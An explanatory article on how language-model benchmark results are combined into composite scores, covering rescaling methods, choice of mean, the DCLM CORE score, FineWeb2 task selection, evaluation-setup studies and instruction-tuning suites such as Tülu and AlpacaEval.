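Removing Minerva moves ANITA ahead of the small Llama model, although neither model's answers change. Minerva had the lowest score on word meanings, which set the bottom of the scale for that task. Without Minerva, the scale covers a narrower range, and ANITA's lead on the task counts for almost twice as much. The plain mean of the two scores puts ANITA ahead with or without Minerva.

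Min-max rescaling can also magnify tiny differences. On a CALAMITA task that asks whether public statements about Italian politics and society are true, the two Llama models and Minerva scored 59.4, 59.3 and 59.2%, and ANITA scored 40.8%. Minerva got its score by labelling 2,020 of the 2,021 statements as true. When all four models are rescaled together, the first three get about 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99. Without ANITA, they get 1, 0.5 and 0.

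With **z-score rescaling**, one of the methods Qian and colleagues compared, adding a model changes the other models' scores. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses it to remove differences in difficulty and scale between data sets. The rescaling gives every benchmark the same variance, so it removes the hidden weights that come from differences in spread, but not those that come from correlation.

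The drawback of averaging z-scores is that benchmarks on which models hardly differ gain influence. For the three tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the mean z-scores are 0.76 for DeepSeek R1, 0.41 for o3-mini, 0.19 for GPT-4o and −1.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so R1 overtakes o3-mini. On counting, o3-mini leads R1 by 13.5 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. On judging causes, R1 leads by half a point, which is one question out of 200 but 0.52 standard deviations.

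Nissim and colleagues avoided z-scores because standard deviations are unstable with only four models.

**Reference scaling** measures scores against chosen models instead of whichever models happen to be in the table. Reflection AI maps the score $f_e$ of a model it wants to match or exceed to 0 and the score $h_e$ of a stronger target model to 1:

$$z_{m,e} = \frac{s_{m,e} - f_e}{h_e - f_e}$$

Scores below 0 and above 1 stay as they are, so a model gets credit for beating the target. Reflection AI replaced the upper references with stronger models during development, and cautions that overall scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

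Changing the reference scores can reverse the ranking of two models as well as shift their averages. Suppose two benchmarks each have a lower reference score of 40 and an upper one of 60. Model A scores 60 and 50, which become 1.0 and 0.5, and model B scores 50 and 58, which become 0.5 and 0.9. A leads by 0.75 to 0.70. A stronger model then raises the upper reference on the first benchmark to 80, which halves the weight of the benchmark on which A was better. A's scores become 0.5 and 0.5, B's become 0.25 and 0.9, and B leads by 0.575 to 0.50.

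Reflection AI estimates the error of an overall gap by resampling the evaluation tasks 10,000 times while holding the references fixed. Its intervals therefore leave out uncertainty in the references, which are also scores on a finite number of questions.

Rescaling can also exaggerate small gains when the baseline is close to the maximum score. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) divides each result's gain over a baseline model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by the room left for improvement. If the baseline already scores 0.95, a gain of 0.02 would count as 40% of the remaining room. The benchmark therefore uses the plain difference, limited to 0.10 in either direction, whenever less than 0.10 is left.

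Some rescaling methods lower a model's score when a new model sets a record. For metrics without a maximum, *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) divides each score by 1.25 times the best score so far, which always puts the best model at 80 out of 100. A model with a raw score of 30 gets 60 when the best raw score is 40, and drops to 40 when a new model reaches a raw score of 60.

*Scientist World* (2026), which compares the research methods that AI models build with those in published papers, avoids this by fixing its set of reference models at publication. It scores later models on the same scale, which has no upper or lower limit, so old and new results remain comparable. However, the weights continue to reflect how much the original models differed from one another, even after much stronger models have appeared.

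### Ratios, and which mean to use

The simplest form of reference scaling divides a score by the score of one reference model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) does this for models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour in order to study it. It divides each model's MMLU accuracy by that of the base model and caps the result at 1, so a model that keeps its accuracy and one that improves it both score 1.

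Averaging such ratios has a flaw that computer scientists found decades ago when they compared the speeds of machines. Suppose system A scores 80 and 20 on two tests, and system B scores 40 and 40:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided by B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B divided by A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Whichever of A and B is the reference, the other comes out 25% better. In an example in the textbook supplement *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, each of two computers appears to be about five times as fast as the other.

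Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

$$\sqrt[n]{\prod_k \frac{A_k}{B_k}} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{\prod_k A_k}}{\sqrt[n]{\prod_k B_k}}$$

Changing the reference machine divides every system's geometric mean by the same number, so the ranking does not change. System A, which scores 80 and 20, ties with system B, which scores 40 on both tasks, since $\sqrt{80 \times 20} = \sqrt{40 \times 40} = 40$.

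Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He argued that a computer should be measured by the time it takes to do a given amount of work, and that a good summary has to follow the total time. In his example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each, with speeds given in millions of operations per second.

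| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time for program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the slowest computer first by a wide margin. The geometric mean ties computers 1 and 2, although one takes nine times as long as the other. The harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals, gives all three speeds in the right proportion because it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, with three processors and two programs with different weights. The processor with the lowest geometric mean time appeared to be the fastest but took the most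 total time. Smith advised combining the raw measurements first and dividing by a reference afterwards.

The same advice applies to accuracies. A composite score relative to a base model should be the ratio of the two models' mean accuracies. A has a mean of 50 and B a mean of 40, so A's mean is 1.25 times B's whichever model is the reference.

Smith's argument for the harmonic mean does not apply to language model benchmarks. Computers in his example do a fixed amount of work in varying amounts of time, whereas models answer a fixed number of questions and get a varying number right. If the benchmarks are the same size, the arithmetic mean of the accuracies is the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, so it is proportional to the total number of correct answers. The micro average is proportional to that total even if the benchmarks differ in size. But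 the total only matters if a correct answer on one benchmark is worth as much as a correct answer on another. A composite that mixes accuracies, partial credits and products of rates has no such total, and no quantity in it corresponds to time in Smith's example.

The geometric mean has its own problems with accuracies. A single score of 0 makes the mean 0. The ranking of two models can also reverse when error rates are averaged instead of accuracies. Suppose model A scores 99% and 90% on two tests, and model B scores 98% and 92%. B has the higher geometric mean accuracy (95.0% against 94.4%), but A has the lower geometric mean error rate (3.2% against 4.0%). The arithmetic mean puts B ahead either way.

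### The harmonic mean in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for a different reason from Smith's. They wanted a score that favours models that do reasonably well on all 23 tasks over models that excel at some and fail at others. For example, a model that scores 80 and 20 on two tasks has a higher arithmetic mean than one that scores 40 on both (50 against 40), but a lower harmonic mean (32 against 40). They add 1 to every accuracy before averaging because the harmonic mean is undefined when a score is 0.

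The penalty for low scores is very large. DeepSeek R1 averages 35.2 across the 23 tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 24.4, but their harmonic means are 6.8 and 9.8. R1 scored 0 on two tasks, which together account for 59% of the sum of reciprocals. If it had scored 5% on both, its harmonic mean would have risen to 13.5, ahead of Gemini's. Raising its third-best score, 75.5% on a test about board-game rules, to 100% would have left its harmonic mean at 6.8.

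Such low scores are also the most likely to come from the protocol. Some models scored below random guessing on some tasks, and Kazemi and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model had failed to finish within its output length and then broken down, leaving no answer to extract. R1's 0 on one of its two tasks is also below random guessing, which gets 1.6% there.

The order of the two models also depends on the added 1, whose only purpose is to avoid dividing by zero. With 10 in its place, R1's harmonic mean would be 27.2 and Gemini's 25.4. The team uses the micro average on BBEH Mini because this version has only 20 questions per task. On it, R1 leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 37.2 to 27.0.

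## How base models are summed up during pretraining

Developers also compute composite scores long before a model is finished. To choose the text for a large pretraining run, they train small models that differ only in their training data, because testing every candidate dataset at full size would take far too much compute. They combine each small model's benchmark results into one score and use the data that produced the best score. A composite used for this purpose has to distinguish between models that are still weak.

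### Small models as a test of data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a contest called DCLM. Participants filter a fixed pool of web pages or mix in other text, train a model on the result with a fixed recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. The smallest model has 412 million parameters and needs 26 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. The largest has 6.9 billion and needs up to 7,300 hours.

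Li and colleagues tried ten ways of choosing data at several model sizes. The scores of the 6.9-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of the 412-million-parameter models, 0.96 with those of the 1.4-billion models and 0.98 with those of the 2.8-billion models. Small models therefore give a good idea of which data will suit a larger one, at least when both are tested on the same tasks.

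Many familiar benchmarks say almost nothing about models this small. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) gives scores for six one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different selection of web text:

| Benchmark | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| SciQ (school science) | 63.7 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag | 36.3 | 40.0 |
| MMLU | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 57.2 | 57.2 |

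All six models are at chance on MMLU, so including it in an average adds mostly noise. On MultiRC they probably give the same answer to nearly every question, so including it adds about the same amount to every model's average.

MMLU scores also depend on how the harness presents the benchmark. Li and colleagues' main harness compares the probabilities of the answer letters, and all their models of about a billion parameters scored around 25%, which is chance level. LightEval, a harness from Hugging Face, compares the probabilities of full answers and put some of the same models above chance. But it showed smaller differences between larger models. Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B all scored 43 to 44% under LightEval, and between 56 and 62% when the harness compared letters. Two 7B models trained on different web collections scored about the same under LightEval but almost ten points apart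 when the harness compared letters.

### The DCLM CORE score

For their main composite, CORE, Li and colleagues kept 22 of the 53 tasks, choosing those that give a steady signal even in small models. The harness marks them in three ways:

| Marking | Tasks with solved examples in the prompt | Tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most probable option | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, language identification (10 each); LSAT analytical reasoning (3) | HellaSwag, COPA, OpenBookQA |
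| Pick the beginning that makes a shared ending most probable | | Winograd, Winogrande |
| Complete the text exactly | Jeopardy, SQuAD, Wikidata facts, bracket sequences, algorithms, invented operators, copying instructions (10 each) | CoQA, LAMBADA |

The list has 22 entries only because it includes HellaSwag twice, once with ten examples and once with none. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) describes the scoring. For the first kind of task, the harness compares the average loss per token of each option, which corrects for length. The second kind uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The harness replaces "it" with each noun in turn and checks which version makes "is too big" more probable. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) explains that for exact completion, the harness feeds in the correct answer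 and checks whether every token of it was the model's first choice. No task requires the model to generate text.

With $a_t$ the accuracy on task $t$ and $b_t$ its baseline, CORE is the mean of the chance-rescaled scores, which Li and colleagues call centered accuracies:

$$\text{CORE} = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{t=1}^{22}\frac{a_t - b_t}{1 - b_t}$$

Every task in CORE has the same weight, whatever its size, except HellaSwag, which has double weight (9%). The copying task has 32 questions and the Wikidata task has 20,321, so one more right answer on the copying task raises CORE by 0.0014, over 600 times as much as one more on the Wikidata task.

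The choice of tasks to average can determine which training data looks better. Li and colleagues filtered web pages with a small classifier that used either single words alone or both single words and word pairs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the pages selected using both had a higher CORE (41.0 against 40.0, on a scale of 100) but a lower average over all 53 tasks (21.4 against 22.1). They concluded that word pairs help. CORE may well be the better guide, because the wider average includes tasks that are too hard for these models, but neither gap is large.

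### One name, several scores

CORE dates from 2024 and is still widely used in late 2026, partly because of nanochat, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training a chat model from scratch. The nanochat leaderboard records how long a run takes to beat 0.2565, the CORE score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-2 took 168 hours to train. The best entry took 3.04 hours in January 2026 and 2.02 hours in March, after the training data changed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the training cost fell from about $43,000 to about $73. The quotation wrongly lists MMLU among CORE's tasks. *SMELT* (2026) reports MMLU separately because CORE doesn't include it.

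The four entries from January to March beat GPT-2's CORE score by between 0.0006 and 0.0037. One more correct answer on the copying task would raise CORE by more than twice the smallest of these margins. *Base model evaluation*, by the Hugging Face user sampathchanda (2025), gives a score for each task in another nanochat run, which allows a rough estimate of the standard error. Combining the errors of the tasks gives about 0.006 for that run's CORE of 0.198, and nearly half of the variance comes from COPA, which has 100 questions. The order of the entries by CORE therefore means little. The time savings are not in doubt, since a slightly longer run would presumably beat GPT-2 by a safer margin.

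The same run scored −0.52 on BoolQ. The baseline for these yes-or-no questions is more likely to be 62%, the score for always answering "yes", than 50%. A 62% baseline puts the model's accuracy at 42%, while a 50% baseline would put it at 24%, which is hard to explain if the model merely failed to learn the task. Some harnesses raise negative scores to zero before averaging, which here would lift CORE from 0.198 to 0.221, far more than the gaps on the leaderboard.

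*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open multilingual models, does raise them to zero. It also averages 18 tasks instead of 22 because of an evaluation error, and it takes the scores of DCLM's own models from their published descriptions instead of rerunning them. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses nanochat's version with 91,037 questions, which is 1,679 more than the total of the task sizes in Li and colleagues' list. It also reports a 17-task variant and the average loss on the right answers. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* averages over three draws of the examples in the prompt, scores a few questions differently, and calls the result an adapted version. These choices don't harm comparisons within each paper, where every model gets the same treatment, but scores from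 different papers are not on one scale.

### Selecting tasks by their signal

Outside English, developers often have no established benchmarks to choose from. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* presented a solution in 2024. The team collected 185 tasks in nine languages, many of them machine translations of doubtful quality. They trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on public web collections, and tested them at regular intervals. About half the tasks gave unreliable scores, and the remaining 96 became a suite with the name FineTasks. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, applied a stricter form of the same recipe and kept 84 of 197 tasks. They used four criteria:

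| Criterion | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over models | 0.5 |
| Low noise | Mean score divided by the standard deviation across four models trained with different seeds | 20, except for generated answers |
| Non-random performance | Best final score minus chance, divided by the noise at the end of training | 3 |
| Ordering consistency | Kendall's τ between the rankings of models at neighbouring checkpoints | None |

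Penedo and colleagues left out early checkpoints, the copies of a model saved early in its training, when they measured ordering consistency, because the rankings there were very unstable. They found no reliable threshold for ordering consistency and recorded it only for information. Two tasks in the final suite fall short on monotonicity, Belebele in Swahili (0.44) and part of the exam collection AGIEval in Chinese (0.46).

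A weakness of the noise criterion is that its numerator is the whole score, including the part that comes from guessing. A two-option test on which models score 60%, with a standard deviation of half a point, has a ratio of 120, but it might be useless for choosing data if all the candidates score within half a point of each other. In the published tables, a two-option story-completion test in Swahili has a ratio of 130, compared with 6.9 for a French question-answering test scored by F1.

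The tasks are meant to separate data sets, and ordering consistency is the only criterion that measures whether they do. Some tasks in the suite score poorly on it. The Turkish version of Belebele, a reading test, has a τ of 0.09, which means that only about 55% of pairs of models kept their order from one checkpoint to the next. By comparison, the Arabic version of HellaSwag has a τ of 0.97.

Penedo and colleagues score multiple-choice tasks in cloze form, without examples in the prompt, since small models cannot yet answer by letter. They rescale the scores for chance and set negative ones to zero. They then average within four categories (reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning) and average the category results. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a Finnish suite, also uses ordering consistency to judge which tasks can predict later results.

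### Category suites in Olmo 3

Developers of large open models now use broader suites. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, divides the tests for base models into an easy suite for small models, a main suite and a held-out suite. Small models rank similarly on the easy and main suites. The main suite uses different protocols for different categories:

| Category | Benchmarks include | Solved examples | Decoding | Metric |
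|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH and a 500-problem sample of it | 4 | Sampling, temperature 0.6 | Exact match after chain of thought, for one try and for several |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | 3 | Sampling, temperature 0.6 | Passing the tests, in one try and in 16 |
| Short answers | SQuAD, DROP, Jeopardy | 5 (none added for CoQA) | Greedy | F1 |

The base suite in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* had only 11 tasks, and most of the mathematics and code benchmarks are new in *Olmo 3*. CORE includes neither word problems nor programming, so a data set that helps only with those would not raise a model's CORE score. Both OLMo reports also include held-out benchmarks that were not used in development decisions. Repeatedly choosing data by the same composite score gradually fits the data to its tasks, and a drop on held-out tasks relative to the others can reveal this.

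### Comparing whole setups

After choosing the tasks, evaluators must still decide how to prompt, score and average them. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo published a systematic study of these choices. They used 26 models of two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Within a language, the models differ only in their pretraining data, which was either web collections or machine-translated English text. The team tested 11 checkpoints of each model on 80 tasks and varied eight choices, which gave 1,488 setups for classification tasks and 96 for text generation.

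To judge a setup, the team applied three of the four criteria above to its composite score instead of to single tasks. Let $s_{f,t}$ be the composite of model $f$ at checkpoint $t$, $p_{f,t}$ the number of tokens it has trained on, $T_f$ its last checkpoint and $F$ the number of models. Monotonicity is the average Spearman rank correlation ρ between tokens and score:

$$\text{Mono} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \rho\big(p_{f,\cdot},\, s_{f,\cdot}\big)$$

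It equals 1 if every model improves at every checkpoint. Non-randomness is the distance from the composite $b$ of a guessing model to the best final score, in units of noise:

$$\text{NonRand} = \frac{\max_f s_{f,T_f} - b}{\hat\sigma}$$

The noise $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last five checkpoints, averaged over models. Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's τ between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the first half of the training period:

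$$\text{RankCons} = \text{mean of } \tau(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the ranking at checkpoint $i$. The team turned each criterion into a percentile rank among all setups for a language and averaged the three into an overall score between 0 and 1.

They also computed win rates. Each contest compares two setups that differ in only one choice, and the setup with the higher value on a criterion wins. An option's win rate is the share of its contests that it wins, averaged over criteria and languages.

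| Choice | Options | Highest win rate at 2B | Highest win rate at 7B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | 0, 5 | 5 (70%) | 5 |
| Prompt wording | One; mean of several; best of several | Best of several | Best of several |
| Formulation | Cloze, lettered, hybrid | Cloze (76%) | Cloze (61%) |
| Correction of probabilities | None, length, prior | Length (55%) | Length |
| Metric | Accuracy, conditional probability, answer probability | Answer probability (93%) | Answer probability (63%) |
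| Rescaling | None, chance, min-max, z-score | Chance | None (56%) |
| Averaging | Over tasks, over categories | Over tasks (56%) | Over tasks |
| Decoding (generated answers) | Greedy, sampling | Sampling (64%) | Not tested |

Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Conditional probability is that probability divided by the total for all the options. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the others, so it misses slow progress in small models. It won 6% of its comparisons. Prompts with five examples did best on monotonicity, winning 84% of comparisons on that criterion.

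By these win rates, the two setups that ranked six Norwegian models nearly in reverse (τ = −0.6) each combined a strong choice with a weak one. One used cloze questions, the best formulation for small models, but scored them by accuracy, the worst metric. The other used lettered options, the worst formulation, but scored them by answer probability, the best metric. The win rates therefore give no clear reason to trust either ranking.

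No rescaling method was consistently best. The team chose among the methods by best complete setup, by the average score of each option, and by win rate. For the small models, these three ways of choosing agreed only in French, where all three selected unscaled scores. All four methods gave nearly the same average results with answer probability, but chance rescaling or no rescaling was clearly better than min-max or z-scores with accuracy.

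The team compared decoding methods only on 18 Norwegian generation tasks. Sampling at temperature 1 did better on average than greedy decoding, but the best complete setup was greedy. Both results can hold because the average covers 48 combinations of the other choices, including many poor ones, while the best setup is a single combination in which greedy decoding worked well with the rest. A setup can also rank first because of a small difference in score.

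Choosing options one at a time gives nearly the best overall score. Taking the option with the best average score for every classification choice gave a setup that scored 0.93 overall, sixth among the 264 setups available in all four languages. The best setup scored 0.95 and differed only in using min-max rescaling.

The team then repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger multilingual models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. Five examples, several prompt wordings and answer probability remained good choices, but accuracy's win rate rose from 6% to 37% and that of lettered questions from 20% to 38%. The win rate of lettered questions on ranking consistency rose from 33% to 71%. Once a model is well above chance and can handle the exam format, accuracy tracks its progress about as well as probabilities do.

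Three models form only three pairs, though, so τ can take only four values (−1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1), and the models differ in architecture and training budget as well as in data. The setups' overall scores at the two model sizes had a rank correlation of 0.66 in Finnish, 0.41 in Spanish, 0.32 in French and 0.30 in Norwegian. A setup that works well on small models may therefore not work well on a large one.

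### What a clean signal leaves out

None of these criteria can show that a composite measures the right thing. Nobody knows which of the six Norwegian collections is best, so the Oslo team had no correct answer to check the setups against. They point out that a setup could do well on all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability or miss differences in the data that matter later.

Their best metric shows how this could happen. Suppose two models answer the same question in cloze form:

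| | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the best wrong answer | Marked by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.12 | Wrong |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.01 | Right |

Model A scores higher than model B on answer probability, although only B picks the right answer. The score rises when a model gives the wording of the answer a higher probability. Training on a collection of text written in the benchmark's style would therefore raise it steadily, whether or not the model got better at choosing the right answer.

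An evaluation setup can also score better on a criterion without being more informative. For example, taking the best score across several prompt wordings beat taking the mean on non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. But the best score is higher than the mean even when a model is guessing, and the baseline for non-randomness assumes a single prompt. The best score was already 3.0 points above the mean at the first checkpoint, after two billion tokens, and the gap was 5.3 points at the end of training.

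When a team selects tasks that give a clean signal, the average also depends on how the team ran the selection, because the size of the test models, their training data and the quality of each translation affect which benchmarks pass. Hugging Face found that a set of pronoun puzzles worked in Russian but not in French. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, failed in Chinese until the team tried a fourth implementation, the only one that native speakers had written.

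In *FineWeb2*, the Arabic suite has 15 tasks and the Telugu suite has five. With category averaging, MMLU makes up 5% of the Arabic score and 25% of the Telugu score. The Thai suite has no common-sense reasoning task. Penedo and colleagues also adjust most answer scores for length by counting tokens, which works because all their models split text into tokens in the same way. Models that split it differently would need another adjustment.

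A team can follow the recipe closely and still end up with a different suite. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combined existing web collections and tested the result in the *FineWeb2* manner, but used 13 Turkish tasks where *FineWeb2* had kept eight. It lists XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, among the tasks with four options and a 25% baseline, although XCOPA questions have two options. If the composite used that baseline, a model that guessed at random would score 0.33 on XCOPA. Because XCOPA is one of four tasks in one of four categories, this would add about 0.02 to the model's composite, and the best Turkish composite is only 0.204.

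In Alrashed and Orabona's experiments, this hardly affects the order of the data sets, because every model gets about the same bonus. It does affect how large the gains look. They report a relative gain of 11.6% for their best Hindi data and 5.5% for their best Turkish data. The absolute gains were nearly equal, with the Hindi composite rising from 0.080 to 0.089 and the Turkish composite from 0.194 to 0.204. The Hindi gain looks twice as large only because the Hindi models were closer to chance.

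## How instruction-tuned models are summed up

A composite score for base models has to show small differences between weak models. Instruction-tuned models have to do what people ask, such as arithmetic, code, translation or advice, so their composites mix more kinds of test, and some of the scores they combine are not percentages of correct answers.

### From task collections to a mixed suite

Before chat assistants became common, researchers mainly wanted to know whether a tuned model could do tasks it had not trained on. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) merged eight collections of language tasks into a set of 1,991. They tuned Meta's OPT models on about 1,500 of these and tested them on 87 tasks, which included tasks from categories left out of training, new tasks from categories used in training, and new examples of training tasks. They used a separate set of 35 tasks to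 choose the training settings.

The same question can take different forms in different collections. In COPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. It answers with the option's number in one collection and with the option's text in three others. The test tasks come with 4.6 prompt wordings on average, so a single figure for a collection has to average over wordings as well as tasks. Iyer and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models on four collections, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The tuned models scored higher on all four. On MMLU and BBH, however, they scored lower than the PaLM and T5 models that another group had tuned on about 1,800 tasks.

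A year later, in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) put together the mixed suite that much later work reused. They wanted to check claims that open models had caught up with ChatGPT. Most of these claims rested on a few tasks and on other models' judgments of the answers. The team tuned LLaMA models on 12 instruction data sets and on mixtures of them, and named the models trained on the broadest mixture Tülu.

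Their "Average" column combines six numbers. One comes from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's responses to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. The score is the percentage of requests on which GPT-4 picks the tested model. The table shows the untuned LLaMA-13B and five of its 14 tuned versions, each named after its training data:

| Benchmark | Solved examples | Metric | Untuned | Chain-of-thought examples | GPT4-Alpaca | ShareGPT | Human-written mixture | Human and GPT mixture (Tülu) |
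|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | Accuracy | 42.3 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K | 8 | Accuracy | 14.5 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| BBH | 3 | Accuracy | 39.3 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 43.3 |
| TyDiQA | 1 | F1 | 43.2 | 47.8 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval | 0 | Success in any of 10 tries | 28.6 | 23.7 | 36.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 0 | Wins against Davinci-003 | None | 6.0 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 35.0 | 56.5 |
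| Published average | | | None | 33.9 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 45.2 |
| Mean without AlpacaEval | | | 33.6 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 | 42.9 |

ShareGPT is a collection of chatbot conversations that users made public. The model tuned on it averages 42.0, and the model tuned on the human-written mixture averages 39.2. Without AlpacaEval, the ShareGPT model averages 36.3 and the other model 40.1. The ShareGPT model leads by 35.5 points on AlpacaEval and trails by an average of 3.8 on the other five benchmarks. AlpacaEval has a sixth of the weight in the published average, and the ShareGPT model would lead with any AlpacaEval weight above about a tenth.

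AlpacaEval has a weight of one sixth in the average, but it accounts for 48% of the variance in the 14 tuned models' averages. Its scores for these models range from 3.2 to 70.5. The model tuned on GPT4-Alpaca, a set of responses written by GPT-4, is fourth in the published ranking and would be ninth without AlpacaEval.

The untuned model has no published average, because Wang and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval on base models, which rarely follow instructions without further prompting. The "Average" column alone therefore doesn't show whether tuning helped. On the other five benchmarks, the untuned model averages 33.6, and eight of the 14 tuned models average less.

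A test like AlpacaEval is worth including because people use tuned models for open-ended requests, which none of the other five benchmarks covers. But across the 13B models, its win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response, so models that gave long, varied answers did well. In one case, human raters disagreed with it. The 7B Tülu model beat the 65B model tuned on the human-written mixture by 48.6 to 43.4 on AlpacaEval, but raters found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a measure should only be one part of a larger evaluation.

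They also publish a second average for the same models. Most of the benchmarks have two settings, such as MMLU with no examples and with five, or TyDiQA with and without the passage that contains the answer. The second average takes the mean of the two settings first and then the mean over benchmarks. For the 65B models this changes which one leads:

| LLaMA-65B tuned on | One setting per benchmark | Mean of both settings |
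|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 56.3 | 48.1 |
| Human and GPT mixture (Tülu) | 56.7 | 47.0 |

Tülu's biggest advantage is on TyDiQA, where it leads by 25 points when the prompt includes the passage. Both models do badly without the passage, so the lead falls to about 14 points in the second average. AlpacaEval has only one setting, so ShareGPT's lead there stays at 11.8 points.

### The suite in data-selection papers

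Researchers who develop methods for choosing training data reused much of this suite. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, introduced DS2, which has a language model rate each training example, corrects ratings that look wrong compared with those of similar examples, and then favours highly rated and unusual examples. They dropped HumanEval and AlpacaEval and averaged MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA. Wang and colleagues had left TruthfulQA out of their average and reported it in a table of safety tests. Yang and colleagues later used the same five benchmarks as Pang, Wei and colleagues.

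Pang and colleagues call these five "OpenLLM Leaderboard tasks", after Hugging Face's public ranking, but the match is loose. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) lists the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's first version as ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K, which leaves out BBH and TyDiQA. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the second version includes BBH but uses MMLU-Pro instead of MMLU, and that updates stopped in 2025.

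*T-SHIRT* (2025), another data-selection paper, also describes its six main benchmarks as leaderboard tasks, but they include BBH instead of Winogrande. It measures TruthfulQA by plain accuracy rather than by Yang and colleagues' product of two rates. The leaderboard's "zero-shot" TruthfulQA prompt contains six question-answer pairs, so that label can be misleading.

The details vary as much as the benchmarks do. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested how well selection methods work on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026) compares ways of choosing examples from a 50,000-example sample of the training data for Tülu 3, a later model in the Tülu series. This table compares both with the original suite and Yang and colleagues' version. A dash means that the comparison does not include the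 benchmark.

| | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Ivison and colleagues, 2025 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | *Rethinking Data Selection*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No examples | No examples | No examples | 5 examples |
| GSM8K | 8 examples, 200 questions | 8 examples, all 1,319 questions | 8 examples, 200 questions | – |
| BBH | 3 examples, chain of thought | 3 examples, chain of thought, all 6,511 questions | 3 examples, no chain of thought, 40 questions per sub-task | 3 examples |
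| TyDiQA | 1 example | 1 example, 5,077 questions | 1 example, 900 questions | – |
| TruthfulQA | 6 examples, outside the average | – | 6 examples | – |
| HumanEval | Any of 10 tries, temperature 0.8 | Any of 10 tries, temperature 0.8, 148 problems | – | Any of 10 tries, temperature 0.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 requests | 755 requests | – | – |
| SQuAD | – | 3 examples, F1 | – | – |
| Summary | Mean of six | Mean of seven | Mean of five, or four for Qwen | Separate scores |

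Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding on everything except HumanEval, and Ivison and colleagues largely follow their procedure. *ClusterUCB* (2025) uses the Tülu project's evaluation software but runs MMLU with five examples in the prompt. It also reports the success rate of a single try on HumanEval, estimated from 20 samples at a temperature of 0.1.

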